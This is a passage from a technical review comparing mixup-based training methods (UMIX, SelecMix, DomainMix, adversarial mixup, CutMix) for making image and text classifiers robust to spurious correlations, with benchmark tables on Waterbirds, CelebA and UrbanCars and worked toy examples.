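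The effect of plain reweighting does not always fade in practice. For example, upweighting by known groups nearly matched LISA on Waterbirds. UMIX itself leaves the images unmixed in half of the training steps on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The theoretical argument for UMIX is a bound, for generalised linear models such as logistic regression, on how much the weighted loss can rise between the training data and new data from the same distribution. For weighted training without mixup, the bound grows with √(d/n), where d is the number of input features and n is the number of training examples. The UMIX bound replaces d with the number of directions in which the inputs vary, as in the bound Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved for ordinary mixup. That number is the same for any positive weights, so this part of the bound does not depend on whether the weights emphasise the right groups.

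### Results for UMIX

The closest earlier method is JTT ("Just Train Twice"), which also trains a first model and upweights the examples it gets wrong, but doesn't mix examples. The table shows worst-group accuracy for the first three datasets and average accuracy in a new hospital for Camelyon17. Only LISA uses group labels in training.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | UMIX | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
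| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 86.0% | 90.0 ± 1.1% | 89.2 ± 0.6% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 81.1% | 85.3 ± 4.1% | 89.3 ± 1.1% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 67.4% | 70.1 ± 0.9% | 72.6 ± 0.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3% | 69.1% | 75.1 ± 5.9% | 77.1 ± 6.5% |

UMIX beats JTT on all four datasets and trails LISA on three of them, by at most four points. Its average accuracy is lower than ERM's: 93.0% versus 97.0% on Waterbirds, and 90.1% versus 94.9% on CelebA.

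The ablation compares UMIX with ordinary mixup and in-group mixup, using figures that Yao and colleagues published. On Waterbirds and CelebA, UMIX is at least 22 points ahead of both. On CivilComments, it leads ordinary mixup by 2.9 points and in-group mixup by only 0.9. On Camelyon17, in-group mixup does slightly better than UMIX, at 75.5%.

Han and colleagues did not test UMIX's weights without mixing, so the ablation can't show how much mixing contributes. A comparison with JTT gives a rough idea. JTT achieves 85% of UMIX's improvement over ERM on Waterbirds, 89% on CelebA and 81% on CivilComments, so emphasising the right examples probably matters more than blending them, as the resampling explanation of LISA would predict. But the two methods also build their weights differently, which could account for some of the remaining gap. On Camelyon17, JTT does worse than ERM while UMIX and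 in-group mixup both do better, so the gain there looks like an effect of mixing.

### Validation without group labels

UMIX trains without group labels, but Han and colleagues used them to choose the final model for their main results. They measured worst-group accuracy on the validation set after every epoch and kept the model that scored highest. They then repeated the test on two datasets, choosing the model by average validation accuracy instead.

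| Dataset | Worst group, chosen with group labels | Worst group, chosen without | Average accuracy, with → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.0% | 88.9% | 93.0% → 93.6% |
| CelebA | 85.3% | 84.6% | 90.1% → 90.4% |

The losses are small, and on CelebA well within the variation between runs. But the test may still use some information about groups. The paper describes choosing the epoch without group labels but lists only one set of tuned values per dataset, so η may have been tuned using group labels. The Waterbirds validation set is also balanced between backgrounds, which makes average accuracy on it a good guide to shortcut use even without group labels. If a team had only a random sample of its training data for validation, average accuracy could favour a model that relies on the background.

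### How SelecMix finds its pairs

*SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) uses pairing rules much like LISA's but replaces the attribute labels with a second, deliberately biased model. This model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that should be similar for similar images. It is trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls the embeddings of images in the same class together and pushes those of other images away.

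A model trained with a contrastive loss first groups images by whatever is easiest to learn, such as colour, and later by class. Hwang and colleagues changed the loss to keep the model at the first stage. They multiply the loss for each same-class pair by p^0.7, where p is the model's current probability that the pair matches. This gives less weight to pairs that the model rates as dissimilar, such as those that differ in colour, so training does less to teach the model what they have in common. On three datasets, the embeddings reflected the spurious attribute throughout training, whereas with the standard contrastive loss the attribute faded from them.

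The biased model and the main model train at the same time. For each image in a batch, called the query, SelecMix looks for a partner in the same batch using one of two rules, chosen at random for the whole batch:

- Under the first rule, the partner is the image of the same class whose embedding is least similar to the query's. For a waterbird on water, this should be a waterbird on land.
- Under the second rule, it is the image of a different class whose embedding is most similar. For a waterbird on water, this should be a landbird on water.

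The program then draws λ uniformly between 0 and 1 and weights the query by the smaller of λ and 1 − λ. The partner therefore makes up at least half of the blend, 75% on average, and supplies the whole label. In the second case above, the blend shows a faint waterbird over a stronger landbird, both on water, and its label is "landbird". Most queries follow the shortcut and most partners should contradict it, so Hwang and colleagues describe the method as adding ordinary images as noise to the rare counterexamples. The method also upweights the counterexamples, because the same ones serve as partners for many queries.

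### SelecMix can reverse a two-valued shortcut

LISA's pairs cancel the correlation because neither example is favoured. SelecMix favours the partner, so it goes further. Suppose it could always find the right pairs in the two-valued example. Under the same-class rule, the blended attribute is λa − (1 − λ)a, where λ is now the query's share and averages 0.25. Its covariance with the label is

(2 × 0.25 − 1) × 0.9 = −0.45.

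Under the different-class rule, the attribute remains a but the label becomes −y, so the covariance is −0.9. With the core feature included and both rules used equally, least squares predicts about 0.50c − 0.74a. This prediction always has the opposite sign to the attribute, so the model is always right when the attribute and label disagree and always wrong when they agree.

This is less of a problem when the attribute has many values. With ten colours, the partners of a red digit are spread over nine other colours, so "not red" is little help in identifying the digit. Imperfect selection also weakens the effect. If only 0.5% of images contradict the shortcut, about 73% of batches of 64 contain none of them, and the partner is then another image that follows the shortcut.

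### Results for SelecMix

Hwang and colleagues tested SelecMix on Colored MNIST, Corrupted CIFAR-10 and BFFHQ. Their Colored MNIST has ten classes, and each digit has its own usual colour, whereas Yao and colleagues used a two-class version. In Corrupted CIFAR-10, each class has its own usual image corruption. BFFHQ contains photographs of faces, with age as the label and gender as the spurious attribute. Hwang and colleagues compared SelecMix with two other methods that use a biased model. LfF upweights examples that are relatively hard for the biased model, and DFA tries to separate biased from core features and swap them between images.

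| Dataset | Share of counterexamples | ERM | LfF | DFA | SelecMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 0.5% | 35.7% | 63.9% | 67.4% | 70.5% |
| Colored MNIST | 5% | 82.1% | 89.4% | 89.9% | 91.6% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 23.3% | 29.4% | 30.0% | 38.1% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 42.0% | 51.0% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 56.2% | 65.6% | 61.6% | 71.6% |

SelecMix has the highest score in every row. Its advantage over ERM shrinks when the bias is weaker, from 35 to 9 points on Colored MNIST and from 15 to 12 on Corrupted CIFAR-10. ReBias, which was designed for colour and texture shortcuts, does better on Colored MNIST (96.9% with 5% counterexamples) than on the other two datasets, where it barely improves on ERM. JTT reaches only 28.6% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples, compared with 41.9% for SelecMix, so upweighting errors alone seems to work less well when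 there are few of them.

The choice of pairs matters here, as it did for LISA. Ordinary mixup scored 76.3% on Colored MNIST with 5% counterexamples and 52.8% on BFFHQ, both below ERM. Hwang and colleagues also gave SelecMix and LISA the true attribute labels to compare their ways of mixing. On Colored MNIST, SelecMix scored much higher than LISA with 0.5% counterexamples (70.6% against 60.9%) but only slightly higher with 5% (90.2% against 88.7%). Favouring the counterexamples therefore seems most useful when they are very rare.

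The BFFHQ result needs caution, partly because the dataset has two classes and its test set contains only counterexamples, so a model that reversed the shortcut would score well. Hwang and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could predict the spurious attribute from the biased model's embeddings. On a ten-class dataset, its accuracy was 95.5% with 0.5% counterexamples and 87.3% with 5%. On BFFHQ, where the attribute is gender, its accuracy was only 59.1%, not far above guessing. A model that barely represents gender probably could not reliably pair faces by it, so the 15-point gain over ERM may have another cause.

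Hwang and colleagues also report each method's best test accuracy during training, because these benchmarks have no unbiased validation set. This treats the methods alike, but a real user could not choose when to stop training this way.

Four further tests used UTKFace, a collection of real face photographs, with a test measure that treats the groups equally.

| Label | Spurious attribute | ERM | LfF | DFA | SelecMix |
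|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Age | 74.1% | 67.9% | 70.3% | 77.0% |
| Age | Gender | 92.0% | 84.9% | 84.2% | 92.1% |
| Race | Gender | 77.7% | 70.7% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Gender | Race | 88.7% | 77.8% | 82.0% | 88.9% |

LfF and DFA made the model worse in all four tests. SelecMix clearly helped in one and made little difference in the others. In these tests it mixed only same-class pairs and gave the mixed images a tenth of the weight of the ordinary ones, which also limited the harm it could do.

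### When errors do and don't mark the minority groups

On Waterbirds and CelebA, the average uᵢ is much higher in the small groups than in the large ones, as UMIX requires. But the group that contradicts the shortcut can have a high average without producing most of the errors. On CelebA, the ERM model's training accuracy on blond women rose slowly to about 84%, which leaves about 3,700 errors among the 22,880 blond women in the training set. Blond men account for at most 1,387 errors. Many of the upweighted images are therefore of blond women whom the model finds hard to classify. Blond is the rarer class, so raising the weight of these images brings the classes closer to balance, which may explain some of the gain on CelebA.

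Wrong labels cause a more serious problem. If we flipped 10% of the Waterbirds labels at random, about 350 landbirds on land would be labelled "waterbird", alongside about 50 correctly labelled waterbirds on land. A model that follows the background would predict "landbird" for all of them, so seven out of eight of these apparent errors would be labelling mistakes. Han and colleagues assume that the training data contain no label noise because it is usually impossible to tell noisy examples from minority ones. They list this assumption as a limitation, since UMIX may focus too much on mislabelled examples when there are any.

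The two-valued example shows how label noise narrows the choice of the weight w. The table assumes that labels are flipped at random, that the first model follows the attribute, and that no mixing is used. The last column gives the values of w for which the second model reaches 90% accuracy in every group, measured against the true labels.

| Labels flipped | Share of errors that are mislabelled | Weights that work |
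|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.1 to 171 |
| 10% | 68% | 1.8 to 8.6 |
| 30% | 89% | 1.3 to 2.3 |

With η = 10, misclassified examples get a weight of 11, which works well on clean data. At 10% noise, the same weight makes the model predict the opposite of the attribute, so its accuracy on the majority falls to 0%. A smaller η would still work, but finding it requires a validation set that reveals the failure.

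*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much label noise hurts methods that rely on losses. Its Waterbirds test includes GroupDRO and AFR. AFR retrains a network's last layer with more weight on poorly fitted examples, while KNN-RAD uses similar examples to correct suspicious labels before retraining. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

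| Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| AFR | 88.3% | 58.7% | 61.2% | 52.9% |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |

AFR loses 30 points at the lowest noise level. GroupDRO also falls sharply even though it has group labels, so knowing the groups isn't enough when a method gives more weight to data with high loss. The comparison doesn't include UMIX or SelecMix. UMIX uses the same kind of signal as AFR, so we should expect its performance to drop too, though mixing might reduce the damage by making wrong labels harder to memorise.

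There is some direct evidence that SelecMix is robust to label noise. Hwang and colleagues randomly relabelled 0.5% to 5% of the training images in versions of Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples. SelecMix remained more accurate than the methods they compared it with. This is a little surprising, because a red 0 labelled "7" is an ideal mixing partner under both rules. It looks unlike the other images labelled "7" and almost identical to the red zeros labelled "0". At 5% noise, mislabelled images outnumber the real counterexamples by more than four to one. Hwang and colleagues suggest that mixup's general robustness explains the result, but they did not test this, and their noise levels are well below those of Jo and colleagues.

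SelecMix also depends on the shortcut being easier to learn than the core feature. An earlier workshop version of *SelecMix* gives a reason to expect this. The way people select data often creates simple, linear links between attribute and label, and networks tend to learn linear patterns first. Hwang and colleagues accept that this assumption may not hold in real data, and that their datasets are partly synthetic and satisfy it by design. If the core feature were easier, the biased model would group images by it, and SelecMix could increase the main model's reliance on the shortcut. With two shortcuts, the errors may mostly reveal the one that the model relies on more.

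Other substitutes for group labels have similar difficulties. SpRAy looks for groups by clustering maps of the image regions that influenced a model's predictions. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), its attribute labels for minority groups were only 20% accurate in the worst case, and correction methods usually worked less well with SpRAy's labels than with the true ones. Label quality fell sharply when the attribute was complex, and the small size of the minority groups probably lowered it further.

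The methods that cope best with noise use a small set of examples with reliable group labels. Jo and colleagues' method, POTER, compares each training image with validation images of the same class from the rare groups, and gives it more weight if its features are similar to theirs. A landbird pictured on land but mislabelled "waterbird" still looks unlike real waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) instead weights examples by their estimated effect on performance on a group-labelled set. The method gave almost all mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero, and gave most correctly labelled ones more weight than majority examples. UMIX's main results already rely on a group-labelled validation set for choosing the model, so a team with such a set could also use it to set the weights.

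## What does adversarial mixup add?

In machine learning, "adversarial" usually describes training in which one part of the system changes to raise a loss and another changes to lower it. Researchers have combined mixup with this idea in three different ways. DomainMix blends images from two domains while a second network learns to tell the domains apart. Interpolated Adversarial Training blends images that an attack has slightly altered. AdAutoMix trains a network to produce the blends that the classifier gets most wrong. All three are called adversarial mixup, but only DomainMix directly addresses differences between domains.

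### DomainMix

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) designed DM-ADA, the method in *Adversarial Domain Adaptation with Domain Mixup*, for unsupervised domain adaptation. In this setting, a team has labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain where it will use the model. Yao and colleagues call the method DomainMix.

An encoder turns each image into features, and a classifier learns to predict the class from the features of the source images. A decoder turns features back into images. A discriminator D then gives each image a score between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning "source". Write x_s for a real source image, and g_s, g_t and g_m for images decoded from source, target and mixed features. The adversarial objective is

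min over encoder and decoder, max over D, of the average of log D(x_s) + log(1 − D(g_s)) + log(1 − D(g_t)) + log(1 − D(g_m)).

Training the discriminator raises this quantity by separating real source images from decoded ones. Training the encoder and decoder lowers it by making every decoded image look like a source image, whichever domain its features came from.

Mixup enters in two places. The features of a source and a target image are averaged with weight λ, which gives the mixed features above. The images themselves are blended with the same λ, and the blend gets λ as its *domain* label. On this blend x_m, the discriminator minimises

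−λ log D(x_m) − (1 − λ) log(1 − D(x_m)),

which is lowest when its score equals λ. A blend that is 70% source should therefore score 0.7. The aim is to make the features insensitive to the domain, both for real images and for points between the two domains.

The ablation tested transfer from Amazon images to webcam images in Office-31, a dataset with 31 classes of office supplies. Accuracy was 76.7% without mixup, 78.1% with blended images, 82.1% with blended features and 83.2% with both. Adding a loss term that controls how far blends lie from each domain raised accuracy to 83.9%.

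Xu and colleagues also measured how well a simple classifier could identify the domain from the features, using the A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the classifier's error rate. The A-distance fell from 1.528 to 1.489, so the classifier's accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.2%. Because the classifier could still identify the domain almost as well as before, the seven-point gain on the task probably came more from something else, such as the regularising effect of mixing, than from invariance.

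*Zero-shot domain adaptation based on dual-level mix and contrast* (2024) extends the approach by mixing examples across both domains and tasks, and again trains the feature extractor against a domain classifier.

### DomainMix on data with a shortcut

Hiding the domain is harder when the domain predicts the label. In the two-valued example, the core feature c matches the label in 90% of examples and the attribute a matches it in 95%, with unrelated errors. So c and a agree in

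0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 86%

of examples. A discriminator that received only c could still guess the attribute 86% of the time. If c matched the label perfectly, it could do so 95% of the time. Pressure to hide the attribute is therefore also pressure to discard the core feature. LISA avoids this conflict because its pairs break the link between attribute and label before the model learns from them.

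Yao and colleagues included DomainMix in their comparison with LISA. The table shows average accuracy and worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset | Average, ERM | Average, DomainMix | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DomainMix | Worst group, LISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% | 76.4% | 63.7% | 53.0% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 94.9% | 93.4% | 47.8% | 65.6% | 89.3% |
| Colored MNIST | 27.8% | 51.4% | 0.0% | 48.0% | 73.3% |
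| CivilComments | 92.2% | 90.9% | 56.0% | 63.6% | 72.6% |

DomainMix did better than ERM on three datasets and worse on Waterbirds. The largest apparent gain was on Colored MNIST, where both of DomainMix's scores are close to random guessing. DomainMix may have stopped the model from following colour without teaching it much about the digits. We would expect this failure if hiding colour also removes information about the label, though unsuccessful training could produce the same scores.

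The evidence of a benefit is better on CelebA, where worst-group accuracy rose by 17.8 points and average accuracy fell by only 1.5. Both measures fell sharply on Waterbirds. Ordinary mixup had a similar problem on that dataset, so heavy blending may be part of the cause. Upweighting, a much simpler method, beat DomainMix by 6 to 35 points across all four datasets.

These scores are weak evidence of how well DomainMix works for domain adaptation, its intended purpose. Yao and colleagues instead ran it on training data with class labels in every domain and no separate set of unlabelled target images.

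### Mixing adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that causes a wrong prediction. Adversarial training puts such examples into the training data by solving

min over θ of the average of max over δ of ℓ(f(x + δ), y),

where θ holds the model's weights and no entry of the change δ may exceed a limit ε. The inner maximum is usually approximated. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, returns to the allowed range after each one, and is a much stronger attack.

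Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on unaltered images. To reduce this cost, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, added mixup:

1. Compute the mixup loss on a batch of clean images.
2. Attack each image in the batch with PGD.
3. Compute the mixup loss on the attacked images, using their original labels.
4. Average the two losses and update the model.

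The table shows their error rates on CIFAR-10 for a wide residual network. The attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.4% | 56.9% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary mixup | 3.3% | 32.6% | 92.8% | 99.3% |
| Adversarial training | 12.3% | 41.9% | 51.0% | 54.9% |
| Interpolated Adversarial Training | 6.5% | 33.8% | 49.9% | 54.9% |

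Adding mixup to adversarial training roughly halved the error on clean images and left robustness to PGD about the same. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, however, the error under 20-step PGD rose from 53.5% to 58.4% with ordinary mixup, though not with manifold mixup. Mixup alone is a poor defence because almost every 20-step attack succeeds against it, even though it beats adversarial training against FGSM.

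Adversarial mixup can attack the images before mixing them, as Lamb and colleagues do, or mix them first and attack the blend. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (2021) distinguishes these two orders and proposes optimising the attack and the mixing together.

*Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020) mixes each image x with an exaggerated adversarial version of itself, x + γδ, where δ is the adversarial change and γ is at least 1. Both images get softened labels. Suppose γ = 2 and the label gives the true class 1 for the clean image and 0.5 for the adversarial one. If the clean image has weight λ = 0.6, the mixed input is x + 0.8δ and the true class gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Because the method uses no second image, a waterbird photographed on water keeps its water background.

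The soft labels address a form of overfitting. Lee and colleagues assume a simplified Gaussian model in which the training sample is so small that some weak features look as reliable as the strong one. Adversarial training then drives the weights of the other weak features to zero, although the best weights for the true distribution are positive.

### The adversarial-loss bound

Ordinary mixup doesn't train on adversarial images, so its resistance to FGSM needs an explanation. Zhang, Deng and colleagues derive one from the penalties R₁ and R₂, which discourage predictions that change sharply with the input. The argument is easiest to follow for logistic regression, where the score is f(x) = θᵀx.

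Suppose an attack can move the input a distance η in any direction. The most damaging move is along θ and changes the score by η‖θ‖. To second order, the loss on one example becomes

ℓ + η |p − y| ‖θ‖ + ½ η² p(1 − p) ‖θ‖².

Now suppose that the average input is zero and that the model classifies every training example correctly. R₁ then equals

m₁ × average over i of |pᵢ − yᵢ| |θᵀxᵢ|,

where m₁ = α/(2α + 1). Let κᵢ be the absolute cosine of the angle between θ and xᵢ, so that |θᵀxᵢ| = κᵢ ‖θ‖ ‖xᵢ‖. R₁ is therefore the same as the first-order attack term with the radius

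ηᵢ = m₁ κᵢ ‖xᵢ‖.

R₂ is at least as large as the second-order term for the same radius. Adding the terms shows that the approximate mixup loss is an upper bound on the approximate adversarial loss, so lowering the mixup loss limits the adversarial loss. Zhang, Deng and colleagues prove the same for ReLU networks without bias terms, with the gradient ∇f(xᵢ) in place of θ.

The radius can be small. In a toy network trained on 100 points, κᵢ exceeded 0.8 for several points but was as low as 0.061 for one. At α = 1, m₁ is one third, so the radius that holds for every example is about 2% of the length of the shortest input. The bound is also loose, because the mixup loss cannot reach zero when the two labels differ. Zhang, Deng and colleagues claim robustness only to small attacks, which tend to be single-step, and this agrees with the FGSM and PGD results above.

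Lamb and colleagues extend the bound to their method. Under similar conditions, the mixup loss on attacked images is approximately an upper bound on the loss when a further small change is added to the original attack.

### Small perturbations and whole backgrounds

Replacing a forest background with a lake changes a picture far more than these attacks allow. A pixel that goes from 50 to 200 changes by 150, almost 19 times the limit of 8 in the CIFAR-10 experiments. A model can therefore give the same answer for every change the attacks allow and still give a different one when the whole background changes.

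In the two-valued example, a model that predicts the sign of *a* is robust to every change smaller than 1, because no such change can turn +1 into −1, but its worst-group accuracy is 0%. The bound gives no protection here, which is consistent with experiments by Yao and colleagues and by Teney and colleagues, in which ordinary mixup did worse than ERM on Waterbirds.

Adversarial training can even create a shortcut. Suppose c now matches the label in every example but is a faint detail, entering the input as 0.02c, while a enters at full strength. ERM would put all the weight on the core feature and classify every group perfectly. Now let an attack change each of the two numbers by up to 0.03. For a linear model with weights w_a and w_c, the score in favour of the correct label under the worst attack is

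y(w_a a + 0.02 w_c c) − 0.03(|w_a| + |w_c|).

The core feature c can add at most 0.02|w_c| to this score, but giving it weight always subtracts 0.03|w_c|. Any weight on c therefore makes the worst case worse for every example, so adversarial training sets w_c to zero and the model relies on a. Worst-group accuracy falls from 100% to 0%. In Interpolated Adversarial Training, the clean half of the loss would restore some weight on c.

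The size of this effect on real photographs would depend on how faint the distinguishing details are. A small attack may erase fine differences in a bird's plumage but may well leave its shape intact.

### Training on the hardest mixtures

The third approach makes the mixing adversarial. A simple version, *Adversarial Mixing Policy for Relaxing Locally Linear Constraints in Mixup* (2021), shifts λ slightly in the direction that raises the loss. The input uses the shifted λ while the label keeps the original one, so the model becomes less sensitive to the exact mixing proportions.

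Choosing the hardest λ can't separate a bird from its background. When a waterbird on water is blended with a landbird on land, the waterbird and the water have the same weight at every λ.

AdAutoMix is more flexible. Qin, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial AutoMixup*, train a generator that takes three images and a mixing ratio for each, and decides how much each image contributes at every location. The label still follows the ratios. The generator maximises

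L(classifier) − 0.3 L(teacher) + 0.7 S.

L is the loss on the generated blend, and the teacher is a slowly updated average of past versions of the classifier. S measures how similar the teacher's output for the blend is to its outputs for the original images. The last two terms keep the blend recognisable. Training minimises the classifier's loss on the generated blends, ordinary mixup blends and clean images, which should make the classifier less sensitive to which parts of an object are visible.

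These restraints improved accuracy on CIFAR-100. A ResNet-18 reached 79.4% with the purely adversarial generator, 80.0% after Qin and colleagues added the losses on ordinary blends and clean images, and 81.6% after they added the teacher and similarity terms. AutoMix, an earlier method whose generator *lowers* the classifier's loss, reached 80.0% with the same network. AdAutoMix also did slightly better than AutoMix on corrupted images (51.4% against 50.8%) and had a lower error under FGSM attacks (75.7% against 82.7%), though most attacks still succeeded.

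In principle, such a generator could produce counterexamples to a shortcut. Suppose a blend is labelled 0.7 waterbird and 0.3 landbird, and the classifier gives "waterbird" a probability of 0.99 on water and 0.01 on land. The loss is 1.39 if the generator shows the lake and 3.23 if it shows the forest, so the adversarial term favours the forest. A waterbird in front of that forest would be a useful counterexample. But a classifier that ignores the bird has the same loss whichever bird appears, so the adversarial term does not favour keeping the waterbird. The teacher term also weakens the incentive to show the forest, because a teacher averaged from the same classifier shares its shortcut.

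Qin and colleagues tested robustness to corruption, FGSM and hidden image patches, but not on data with labelled spurious attributes. None of these papers on adversarial mixup, including Yao and colleagues' comparison, directly tests what happens to each shortcut when several labelled spurious attributes predict the label at once. The closest result is DomainMix's 63.6% on CivilComments, which has eight identities. But Yao and colleagues reported only the worst group's score, so we can't tell from it whether reducing reliance on one identity increased reliance on another.

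## What happens to mixup-trained models when two shortcuts are present?

More than one clue in a photograph, besides the object itself, may predict the label. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) built a dataset with two labelled shortcuts and used it to test ordinary mixup, CutMix and two other augmentation methods. Ordinary mixup slightly reduced reliance on both shortcuts, but the model still did worse than guessing when both pointed to the wrong answer. CutMix made the model far more dependent on the background.

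### UrbanCars

Each image in the UrbanCars dataset shows a car in the centre, a scene behind it and another object to its right. The label is the type of car, either urban (such as a sedan or hatchback) or country (such as a truck or van). The background is also urban or country, such as an alley or a forest road, and so is the object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. Li and colleagues cut the cars and objects out of photos in existing collections and pasted them onto the scenes, much as Sagawa and colleagues did for Waterbirds.

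The background and the object each match the car in 95% of training images. The two are independent within each class, so both match in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of images. The 4,000 training images per class are divided as follows.

| Background | Object | Share of each class | Images per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the car | Matches the car | 90.25% | 3,610 |
| Conflicts | Matches | 4.75% | 190 |
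| Matches | Conflicts | 4.75% | 190 |
| Conflicts | Conflicts | 0.25% | 10 |

The two classes have four combinations each, which makes eight groups. The rarest groups have ten training images each, compared with 56 in the smallest group of Waterbirds. In the validation and test sets, each attribute matches the car in half of the images.

### The three gaps

Li and colleagues first compute in-distribution accuracy, which weights each group's test accuracy by the group's share of the training set. They then subtract it from the accuracy on three sets of groups:

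- The background gap uses the groups where only the background conflicts with the car.
- The object gap uses the groups where only the object conflicts.
- The joint gap uses the groups where both conflict.

A gap of −15 means accuracy is 15 points lower on those groups than in distribution. The groups used to compute the joint gap make up 0.25% of the weight in distribution, so raising accuracy on them from 28% to 100% would add less than 0.2 points to in-distribution accuracy.

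Worst-group accuracy would detect a failure on these groups, but it would not show which shortcut the model uses. We can check this by adding a second attribute b to the two-valued example. Like a, it matches the label in 95% of examples, and its errors are unrelated to those of a and of the core feature c. Here a represents the background and b the object. The least-squares prediction from all three is about 0.20c + 0.42a + 0.42b. When a and b disagree, their terms cancel and the prediction follows c, so accuracy is 90%. When both are wrong, they outweigh c, so the prediction is always wrong.

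| Prediction | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the background a | 95.0% | −95.0 | +5.0 | −95.0 | 0% |
| Follows the object b | 95.0% | +5.0 | −95.0 | −95.0 | 0% |
| Least squares on c, a and b | 98.8% | −8.8 | −8.8 | −98.8 | 0% |
| Follows the core feature c | 90.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 90% |

The first three models have the same worst-group accuracy but make very different errors. The least-squares model has a very large joint gap even though both of its single gaps are small, because when one attribute is wrong, the other usually compensates.

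Ordinary mixup changes none of the numbers for the least-squares model, because it leaves the weights unchanged, as it did with one attribute.

### Results on UrbanCars

Li and colleagues trained all the layers of a ResNet-50 with each method and averaged the results over six runs. Besides ordinary mixup and CutMix, they tested AugMix and Cutout, which blanks out a random rectangle in each image. The last column of the table shows the accuracy when both attributes conflict with the car, calculated by adding the joint gap to in-distribution accuracy.

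| Training | In-distribution accuracy | Background gap | Object gap | Joint gap | Accuracy when both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6% | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 | 28.4% |
| Mixup | 98.3% | −12.6 | −9.3 | −61.8 | 36.5% |
| CutMix | 96.6% | −45.0 | −4.8 | −86.5 | 10.1% |
| Cutout | 97.8% | −15.8 | −10.4 | −71.4 | 26.4% |
| AugMix | 98.2% | −10.3 | −12.1 | −70.2 | 28.0% |

The ERM results resemble those of the least-squares model. The two single gaps add up to 26.5 points, but the joint gap is 69.2.

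Mixup was the only one of the four augmentations to shrink all three gaps, and it also had the highest in-distribution accuracy. But on cars where both attributes conflict, it raised accuracy only from 28.4% to 36.5%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always followed the shortcuts would get 0%. The task is learnable, since Last Layer Ensemble, the method that Li and colleagues propose, reaches 90.8% on the same groups.

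A penalty on the size of the model's raw scores, a general-purpose remedy that uses no information about the shortcuts, worked better than mixing. It reduced the joint gap to −36.1, with an accuracy of 61.2%, mainly by weakening the object shortcut (a gap of −3.6). The background gap hardly changed.

Li and colleagues say a method amplifies a shortcut if its gap is larger than ERM's. By this standard, Cutout amplifies the background shortcut and AugMix the object shortcut, but the differences are only 0.5 and 0.9 points. ERM's background gap itself ranges from −14.6 to −15.4, depending on which shortcut labels the researchers used to decide when to stop training. The test groups are also small. Li and colleagues report 500 test images, while *Inference Dynamics* (2026), which uses the same dataset, reports 1,000. If the eight groups are equal in size, each gap would depend on 125 or 250 images,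 and AugMix's 0.9 points would amount to one or two images per run. Mixup's improvement when both attributes conflict would be about 10 or 20 images, which is harder to attribute to chance, though Li and colleagues do not report the spread between runs.

Two details of the set-up limit what we can infer about Mixup. First, Li and colleagues used α = 0.2, which blends most images only lightly. Yao and colleagues used α = 2 when they found that mixup damaged accuracy on Waterbirds, so heavier mixing might have given a different result on UrbanCars. Second, Li and colleagues trained for up to 300 epochs and used the labels of both shortcuts to select the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so a team without those labels might choose a worse epoch.

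### Why CutMix strengthens the background shortcut

CutMix tripled the background gap and lowered accuracy from 28.4% to 10.1% when both attributes conflicted. Li and colleagues attribute this to CutMix's area-based labels, which train the network to predict how much of the picture comes from each class. The background usually covers most of that area.

In UrbanCars, Li and colleagues scale each car to fit a square half as wide as the image, or 25% of its area, and each object to fit a square a quarter as wide, or about 6%. Background therefore fills at least 69% of every image.

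As in the earlier Waterbirds example, a patch may contain only scenery and still change the label. It can also hide the original car. If CutMix pastes the central quarter of a country image into the centre of an urban one, the patch can completely cover the urban car and replace it with the country car, but the label is still 0.75 urban. In both cases, the proportions of street and countryside are close to those in the label and the visible car is a poor guide to it, so a network gets the lowest loss on such images by using the background.

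*OA-CutMix* (Nauen, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) measured the mismatch on ImageNet. It used a segmentation model to find the pixels that belong to each labelled object, then compared each image's share of the visible object pixels with its share of the label. The two differed by 21.5 percentage points on average. In 17% of the mixed pictures, one image had no visible object but still received part of the label. For the smallest fifth of objects, this figure was 33%.

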